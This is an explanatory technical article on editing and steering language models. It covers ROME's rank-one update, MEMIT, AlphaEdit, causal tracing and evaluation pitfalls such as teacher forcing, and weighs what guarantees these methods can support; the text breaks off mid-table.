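# What model editing and steering of language models can and cannot guarantee, measured against assurance standards

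## What are model editing and steering, and what would it mean to guarantee them?

Model editing and steering change how a language model behaves after training. Model editing changes the trained model itself, and is meant to alter one or a few facts and leave the rest alone. Steering changes numbers the model computes while it runs, without changing the stored model. Operators want guarantees because they have to correct a wrong fact or suppress a behaviour without damaging anything else. Certifiers, the bodies that approve safety-critical products such as aircraft parts and medical devices, want them because they would have to rely on a correction that somebody else made.

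### How a transformer computes an answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce more than one token, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which OpenAI's GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle".

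The calculation begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that appears in many editing experiments). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "of" can take up something computed earlier at "Needle". The feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. For one token at layer $\ell$,

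$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h$ is the token's running vector, $a_\ell$ the output of attention and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP. The running vector is the residual stream. If one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that attention and the MLPs have added since, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

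Weights are the entries of the model's matrices, which are set by training and then stay the same for every input. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, so they vary with the input. An engineer can alter the final sum by changing the weights that produce one of its terms, which is the usual form of editing, or by adding another term during the run, which is steering.

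### Four ways to change the answer

Suppose someone wants a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Researchers often test on false claims like this because the model initially gives them a low probability, so it cannot pass the test by luck.

The oldest method is more training. An operator can retrain the model from the beginning on corrected data, at enormous cost, or fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples of the new statement until "Paris" becomes likely. Fine-tuning can also change the model's answers about other subjects. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on single false statements, the new answer became more likely than the old one every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. Their training objective rewarded the new answer and had no term to protect the others.

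Alternatively, the operator can leave the model unchanged and put the sentence "The Space Needle is in Paris" into the prompt, before the user's question. Retrieval systems automate this by searching documents and inserting the relevant passage. The correction lasts only while the text is in the prompt. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, say that prompting needs very little data and computation but is sensitive to wording and to the order of examples. Barez and colleagues add that it often controls behaviour better than more invasive methods, though models follow instructions less well as a conversation grows longer, and an attacker who bypasses the prompt is dealing with the unaltered model.

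Model editing changes the weights through a calculated update to a few matrices instead of general training. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), alters one matrix in one MLP so that, for the Space Needle, it outputs a vector that leads to "Paris". The change is permanent and affects every user. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two other families of editor: networks trained to convert an edit request into a weight change, and systems that store the new fact in a memory separate from the model.

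Steering adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model generates text. Researchers commonly compute this vector by taking the average activation on texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that don't. In the simplest form of steering, the operator adds the same vector for every question. This makes it a poor way to get the model to say that one particular tower is in Paris, because the vector would also affect answers about other towers. Steering is better suited to changing behaviours. For example, if a user insists that the Space Needle is in Portland and the model tends to give way, a vector against sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) can make the model more likely to stay with Seattle. Removing the vector restores the original model exactly. Ostermann and colleagues, who compare steering with fine-tuning and prompting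 on eight criteria, consider this reversibility particularly important in safety-critical settings, where an operator may have to switch off a change immediately.

### What an edit should change, and what it should leave alone

The edit scope is the set of inputs whose answers an edit should change. Four terms describe how well an editor respects it.

| Term | Meaning | Example after the Space Needle edit |
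|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for editing | "The Space Needle is located in the city of": Paris |
| Paraphrase success | Share of reworded prompts that get the new answer | "Which city do you visit to go up the Space Needle?": Paris |
| Specificity | Share of prompts outside the edit scope whose answers stay as they were | "Pike Place Market is located in the city of": still Seattle |
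| Ripple effect | A change in another fact that should follow logically from the edited one | "In which country does the Space Needle stand?": France |

The names vary from paper to paper. Many authors write "reliability" for efficacy and "locality" for specificity, and call paraphrase success "generalisation", a word that elsewhere in machine learning means performance on data not used in training. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also measures "portability", which is whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning. The paraphrases can be mild. One in that paper changes "What programming language was used to write OpenCV?" to "What is the language of OpenCV?"

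Scoring rules also vary, and they matter more than the names. Meng and colleagues created CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and neighbouring facts. On this dataset, they counted an edit as effective if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. On zsRE, an older set of factual questions, they required the new answer to be the most probable of all. Scorers also differ in whether they use teacher forcing, which means supplying the earlier tokens of the correct answer while the model predicts the later ones. Gu and colleagues measured an editor called AlphaEdit both ways on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its efficacy was 96% with teacher forcing and 78% when the model had to produce the whole answer itself, as it does in real use.

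Specificity depends heavily on which outside prompts the tester picks. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by fine-tuning, its accuracy on the randomly chosen unrelated facts of zsRE fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, where the outside prompts concern neighbouring subjects that share the old answer, the same method lowered the model's score from 78.1% to 40.4%. The damage is concentrated near the edited fact, so a test that samples from all possible facts mostly misses it. GPT-2 XL scores well below 100% on both tests even before any edit, so an editor's specificity score means little without that baseline.

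The idea of ripple effects comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which introduced the RippleEdits benchmark. According to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), its tests cover facts that a logical rule ties to the edit, questions that chain two facts together, other names for the edited subject, and facts the edit should leave unchanged. *ChainEdit* (2025) accordingly uses "ripple effects" for both wanted consequences and unwanted side effects. Side effects are better counted separately, under specificity, because an editor that changes more of the related facts may do well on wanted consequences and badly on side effects.

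Testing an edit requires deciding how far its consequences should extend. RippleEdits stops at two steps, and its creators acknowledge that it covers a small fraction of the possible cases. An edit may not even carry over to a simple reversal of the edited statement. Meng and colleagues found that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit. In other cases, there is no agreed answer about what should change. Seattle built the Space Needle for its 1962 world's fair, but should a model that now places the tower in Paris move the fair as well? Correcting a real error is easier because the facts determine the right consequences, but someone still has to write them down before anyone can test them.

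### Why both count as interpretability methods

Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean research into what a model has learned in training and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal computations behind a behaviour. Researchers test a proposed explanation by changing the part in question and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound-recognition network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of its first feed-forward module with the output saved from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and its classification changed. The researchers concluded that this module helps cause the classification.

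Editing and steering both intervene on a network based on a hypothesis about where it represents something. Editing with ROME rests on the hypothesis that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the last token of its name. Meng and colleagues reached this hypothesis by scrambling the subject's name with random noise, restoring single activations to their original values, and recording which restorations brought back the right answer. Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as refusal or sycophancy corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that adding more of that direction produces more of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite several representations that do not fit it.

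A successful edit does not prove a hypothesis about where a fact is stored, and strong evidence for the hypothesis does not assure that the edit will work. For *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, located each by the noise-and-restore method, and edited each at several layers. If the method finds where facts are stored, edits should succeed best there. At layer 6, ROME's usual place in this model, the correlation between the location result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location result raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. An edit can evidently override a fact from a layer where, by the best available measurement,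 the fact was not stored.

Steering has a similar weakness. A steering vector may shift several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism that has little to do with the concept it is named after. Evidence that an intervention works must therefore come from the changed model's behaviour or from a proof about that model, not from an explanation of why the intervention works.

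### Three strengths of guarantee

The weakest guarantee is that the model behaved as intended on the inputs tested, for example that an edited model answered "Paris" to fifty particular prompts. Anyone with the same model and settings can check this by running the prompts again, but it doesn't establish how the model will answer any other prompt.

A statistical claim is that the change fails at no more than a stated rate on a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose an operator randomly samples 300 questions that users have asked about the Space Needle, and the edited model answers all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of this happening would be at most $0.99^{300}$, about 4.9%. The operator can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The claim stops applying once users begin to ask differently, and it doesn't cover someone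 who searches for wording that makes the edit fail.

Published editing results are statistical claims about an editing method, though they often look like claims about a single edit. Meng and colleagues report that ROME on GPT-J had a paraphrase score of 99.1% on 2,000 CounterFact records, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.3 points. That score is an average over the dataset's own mix of facts and rewordings, with two rewordings per fact. A particular edit, such as the one about the Space Needle, could still fail on half the ways of asking about it.

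A universal claim holds for every input in a stated set. If the set is small, testing is enough. Five names for the Space Needle and twenty question templates make a hundred prompts, and an operator can run them all to establish that the model answers "Paris" to every one. This guarantee covers the whole set, but it may be less useful than the statistical one if users seldom keep to the templates. Larger sets can't be tested exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different texts of twenty tokens. A universal claim over a set of that size needs formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model satisfies a stated property for all inputs in the set. The proof also needs an exact definition of the set, and there is none for "every way of asking where the Space Needle is" or for "every request that the model ought to refuse", which a universal claim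 about steering towards refusal would have to cover.

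## How does editing a fact in a model's weights work?

ROME computes its change to a model from an explicit formula, so anyone can work out which claims about the edited model follow from the mathematics and which need testing. Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact about a subject. They then derived a change to one matrix there that gives the matrix a new output for the subject and alters its other outputs as little as possible.

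### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the noise-and-restore technique they used for the first stage, runs the model on the same prompt three times. In the clean run, with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researchers record every activation. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses information about which building the prompt concerns. The third run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researchers put the recorded activation back and let the model compute everything after it as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried enough information to recover the fact. The indirect effect measures how much probability comes back:

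$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues found that, across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activation at layer 15 of the subject's last token raised it by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction there.

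To find out which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and of attention separately. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. The researchers had to restore about ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP's output generally had a negligible effect. The evidence therefore concerns a range of layers, although ROME edits only one. They justify editing a single layer by conjecturing that any MLP in the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

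There are also exceptions that the averages don't show. For "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" triggers retrieval of the manufacturer, and the model's recall of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered doesn't depend on the word "Electric". ROME uses the last token of the subject even in these cases.

### Keys and values

The second matrix of an MLP, $W$, multiplies a vector $k$ from the first half of the MLP to give the output $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value stored under it. On this view, the key computed at "Needle" identifies the subject, and the value contains what the model has learned about that subject.

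A matrix can hold many such pairs at once, and it can return every value exactly if the keys are all perpendicular. When keys overlap, changing the value for one also changes the output for the others. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 keys can be mutually perpendicular, but the model has to handle far more subjects than that.

Any matrix can be described as mapping keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from this observation and applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Describing a matrix this way therefore does not by itself show that the model learned to store facts in it.

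To edit the Space Needle's location, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the tower and a new value $v_*$. It computes the key by running the model on texts that end in "The Space Needle", each with a different short random beginning, and averaging the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token. The averaging helps the edit work in different contexts. Without the random beginnings, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

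This key identifies the subject but often contains nothing about which fact the prompt asks for, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by", the model computes the same key at "Needle", so an edit changes the value for both. Whether the edit changes the model's answer about the location without changing its answer about the designer depends on the new value and on what the later layers compute from it.

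ROME finds the new value by search. It replaces the MLP's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, without changing any weights yet. The search minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's prediction with the trial vector in place, $P$ is its original prediction, $p$ is the editing prompt and the $x_j$ are the random beginnings. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second measures how far the predictions for $p'$, the prompt "The Space Needle is a", have moved from the original ones, and so discourages a vector that turns the tower into something else.

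The second term covers only one prompt, and it sometimes fails. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, and the edited model described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office, a failure they call essence drift. The search runs for at most 20 steps, so $v_*$ is only the best vector found in those steps on a handful of prompts.

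### The rank-one update

The remaining problem is to change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME chooses the new matrix $\hat W$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit for the old pairs, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Write $C$ for $KK^\top$, and use a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ to impose the constraint. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

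$$\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting $WC = VK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, and assuming it is invertible,

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means, and its effect on any key $k$ has a simple form:

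$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every output shifts along the same direction, from the edited key's old value towards its new one. How far each output shifts depends on $\alpha(k)$, which measures the overlap between $k$ and $k_*$. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys, collected at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the same problem without the assumption about training. Among all matrices that send $k_*$ to $v_*$, the formula gives the one whose outputs have the smallest mean squared difference from the original outputs over the keys that $C$ represents.

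### A two-dimensional example

A small case shows what overlap does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the original matrix returns every key unchanged. Let $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,1)$. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is $(-1,1)$ and the denominator is 1, which gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

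The edited key now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The perpendicular key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, used to return $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now returns $(0, 1.4)$.

The shift contributes to paraphrase success if the model computes the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ for a reworded question about the Space Needle, but it does damage if the model computes that key for Pike Place Market. The formula contains only the overlap between vectors, so it cannot distinguish a paraphrase from a neighbouring subject.

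The matrix $C$ partly protects keys that are common in the sample. Suppose the sample consists of nine copies of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and one copy each of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The formula then moves $(0.6, 0.8)$ only to about $(0.51, 0.89)$, but the rare key $(0,1)$, which the first update left unchanged, now returns $(0.64, 0.36)$. The total disturbance over the sample is smaller than with the first update, but more of it falls on a key that is rare in the sample.

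### Editing many facts: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. In MEMIT, a successor that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for thousands of facts at once, the new pairs no longer act as constraints. Their errors join the errors on the old pairs in one sum of squares. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the new values as columns of $V_1$, the update is

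$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ is the gap between the new values and what the matrix currently returns. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses (typically 15,000). A larger weight protects old outputs more and writes the new facts less completely.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first searches for a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change. Because this alters the activations in later layers, the algorithm recomputes them before layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remaining change. This continues until layer 8 supplies all that remains. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was 96.7%, compared with 21.0%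 for ROME applied one fact after another.

MEMIT offers this flexibility but is less exact than ROME. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME imposes each new fact as an equality, while MEMIT only minimises a squared error. The difference showed when *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied both to GPT-J one fact at a time. ROME's efficacy was 100% until the model broke down, and MEMIT's was always a little lower.

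AlphaEdit tries to make the protection of old facts exact instead. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from a matrix $K_0$ of 100,000 keys for facts sampled from Wikipedia. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, adding it to $W$ leaves the output for every one of these keys unchanged. Such an update can only use directions perpendicular to all the sampled keys, which make up what Fang and colleagues call the null space of $K_0$. AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keeps those whose eigenvalue is zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and forms the projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$. For a first batch of edits, its update is

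$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,(K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Later batches add a term to protect the facts from earlier ones.

In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01, as they say in a footnote. The update can therefore use directions that the sampled keys contain weakly, and it preserves the keys' outputs only approximately. Exact zeros are rare because 100,000 varied keys will usually span the whole space. An update that preserved the outputs of all these keys exactly would also preserve the output of every linear combination of them, which would leave no direction in which to write the edit.

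The same trade-off appears in the two-dimensional example. The table gives each method's output for three keys. The MEMIT row uses one layer and $C_0 = I$, and the AlphaEdit row takes $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the key to preserve.

| Update | $(1,0)$, should become $(0,1)$ | $(0.6,0.8)$, should stay | $(0,1)$, should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, $C = I$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) |
| ROME, nine copies of $(0.6,0.8)$ in the sample | (0, 1) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.64, 0.36) |
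| MEMIT | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0, 1) |
| AlphaEdit | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.29, 0.71) |

AlphaEdit leaves the protected key's value unchanged, but it writes only 39% of the new value and changes the value of a key outside the sample. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they have more room for edits, but the same kind of constraint applies.

Hypernetwork editors use a trained network instead of such a formula. MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains a separate network to convert the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a more targeted weight change, and *PropMEND* (2025) extends it. When such an editor preserves the model's other behavior, it does so because its training rewarded this. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) adds that MEND depends on the weights of the model it was trained on and gradually stops working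 as edits change those weights.

### What the algebra guarantees

ROME guarantees only that, after the edit, the chosen matrix returns $v_*$ when it receives $k_*$, up to rounding error. In the terms used for guarantees, this is a universal claim over a set whose only member is $k_*$, a vector inside the model.

The key is an average over random beginnings, so a user's prompt may never produce exactly that vector, though a real question gives a key somewhere near it. Across the beginnings used for the average, $\alpha$ averages exactly 1, but it can be higher or lower for any one of them, so the output can overshoot or fall short of $v_*$. Even if the output is exactly $v_*$, the model answers "Paris" only if the later layers respond as they did during the search. The derivation doesn't describe those layers, which are nonlinear and also take in the rest of the prompt.

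On the side of preservation, ROME guarantees that the disturbance is as small as the constraint allows, on average over the sampled keys. The average is even known in advance. If $C$ is scaled to be the mean of $kk^\top$ over the sample, the mean squared change in output is

$$\frac{\|v_* - Wk_*\|^2}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

An operator could compute this average change for every edit and reject edits above a limit. But the average over all the words of Wikipedia can be small even when the change is large for the few keys that resemble the edited one, and those keys belong to the subjects the edit is most likely to affect. Meng and colleagues found that a single ROME edit to GPT-J lowered the score on neighbouring subjects in CounterFact from 83.0% to 78.9%.

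Fang and colleagues make a stronger claim for AlphaEdit. They say they have proved that the edited model's output stays the same for queries about the preserved knowledge. If the null space is exact, this holds for a prompt whose keys are all combinations of sampled keys, at every token and in every edited layer, because the edited layers then pass the same output to the rest of the model as before. The proof doesn't cover other prompts, and the threshold of 0.01 weakens it even for the sampled keys. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT it fell to 51.6%, so the projection helps, but it didn't keep the model's outputs on those subjects the same.

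### Does it matter where the fact is stored?

The formula works for any matrix in any layer, and causal tracing serves only to choose which one to edit. Meng and colleagues argued that tracing is a good way to choose, because their edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest average effects.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts which layer is best to edit for a particular fact, which challenges this argument. Tracing placed many of their facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit in GPT-J, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits still worked.

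In their main test, ROME did well at every layer except the last, so most of the variation in success must come from the gap between the last layer and the others. That may have left tracing little to explain. But the result held when they scored paraphrases or neighbouring subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL, zsRE or another way of locating facts. They also tried four tasks that should depend more on location, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all tasks and editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

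Tracing did best on a task the researchers had built to resemble it, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Its contribution there was statistically significant, but an operator would still have done better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing. They think it shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, rather than which layer to edit, and they credit it with having pointed to the subject's last token. To explain why edits succeed elsewhere, they suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Meng and colleagues made a similar conjecture about the middle layers, but this one has to extend to layers near both ends of the model. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their explanation. Swapping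 a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream. Their experiments also cover only models of up to 6 billion parameters and short English prompts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. They report a case where such edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model for the target behaviour. A successful edit at the supposed location of a behaviour is therefore little or no evidence that the behaviour is located there.

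### Inside a successful edit

If we can learn little about an edit from where the old fact was stored, it may be more useful to examine the model afterwards. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) did this in *The Anatomy of an Edit* for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact into the prompt. They compared how much adding the output of each attention block and MLP to the residual stream raised the log-probability of a given answer before and after the edit. They used about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method, in GPT-2 XL and in LLaMA2-7B.

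In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the support for the new answer. MLPs contributed almost nothing to the new answer in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. Attention and MLPs together reduced support for the old answer, mainly in the middle layers.

This result is probably consistent with ROME, which edits an MLP. Cao and colleagues measured at the last token of the prompt. According to Meng and colleagues, the edited MLP acts earlier, at the subject's last token, and attention then copies the result to the end. A measurement at the end would therefore show that copying as attention's contribution. The pattern also appears with in-context editing, which changes no weights, so it may reflect how these models produce new answers in general more than anything specific to weight edits.

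Because the measurements are observational, Cao and colleagues also tested an intervention. Their steering method, MEGA, leaves the weights unchanged and alters activations when a prompt appears to fall within the edit scope. In tests on 120 CounterFact edits with GPT-2 XL, it reached 99% efficacy when applied to attention and the residual stream in layers 15 to 40. The same intervention in layers 0 to 16 reached only 2%, and steering MLP outputs alone in layers 15 to 40 reached 3%. These results support the finding about depth, but they are weaker evidence that attention has a special role, since steering the residual stream alone in layers 15 to 40 reached 98%.

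The experiments cover only single edits in two fairly old models, but they suggest why inspecting the edited matrix can't establish that an edit works. Much of the new answer's support comes from parts of the model that the edit didn't change, and these parts also respond to everything else in the prompt. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL held in 36% of cases when Cao and colleagues added a passage casting doubt on the new answer, and in 7% when the passage confidently restated the old fact.

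## Does an edited fact hold when the model is used?

Published efficacy scores for single edits are often above 95%, but many come from tests that give the model part of the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the average success rate of six editors fell from 96.8% to 38.5% when the edited models had to produce the whole answer themselves.

### What teacher forcing hides

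The usual tests supply part of the correct answer through teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?", whose correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Suppose the edit has failed and the model still names Beyoncé. If one treats each word as a token, the test runs like this:

| Part of the correct answer supplied | Model's next token | Correct token | Match |
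|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| BC Jean | is | and | no |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

Three of the five tokens match, so the edit scores 60%. On its own, the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer". With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies "BC", so the model only has to continue a name it would not have started itself. Teacher forcing makes a large difference even without an edit. In Gu and colleagues' tests on zsRE questions, an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without it.

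Yang and colleagues built their own test, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three existing general-knowledge sets. Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, had answered 12,715 of them wrongly, and they edited a fresh copy of the model for each of these. In the test, the edited model was given an instruction followed by a question, and it generated text until it produced a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. A second language model then judged whether the answer was correct.

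A variant of fine-tuning did best, at 61.1%, followed by ROME at 58.5%, MEMIT at 55.2% and MEND at 33.3%. WISE and GRACE, which store new facts in added memory instead of changing the existing weights, reached 21.6% and 1.2%. Harder questions explain little of the drop. When Yang and colleagues changed only the testing method, the average success rate across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

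Testing edits only on questions the model gets wrong also avoids crediting an edit for an answer the model already knew. On Gu and colleagues' zsRE questions, a judge model accepted 34% of the model's answers before any editing. HalluEditBench, a 2024 benchmark, addressed this problem by collecting more than 6,000 factual errors that language models had actually made. The HalluEditBench paper also concludes that scores on the older datasets are a poor guide to how well an editor corrects real errors.

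To separate the effects of their changes, Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on 3,000 QAEdit questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows their results, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
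| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Judge model instead of token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer runs until the model ends it | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Scores for every editor except GRACE fall most in the last row, where the evaluator no longer cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw in the usual tests, but they count leaking the correct answer's length as part of teacher forcing. The final figures are also rough, since ROME scored 69.1% in the main experiment on the same model.

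Some answers that run on are worse than others. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, but a reader would still learn the right name. Asked who was the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, another began with the target answer, "Mary Kom", but continued that she "is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics", which no longer answers the question. The 38.5% therefore mixes edits that never took hold with edits whose answer the model expresses badly. A better way of ending answers might fix some of the latter.

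### Negated questions and true/false checks

A model that generates the new answer in full may still have learned only to produce a certain word after a certain name. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by asking questions to which the new answer is wrong. They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

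One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu and colleagues then prompted the edited model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Many continuations would be acceptable, but "English" contradicts the edit. The table shows how often the edited Llama model gave the new answer, as a range over the nine editors.

| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Negated prompt |
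|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
| zsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

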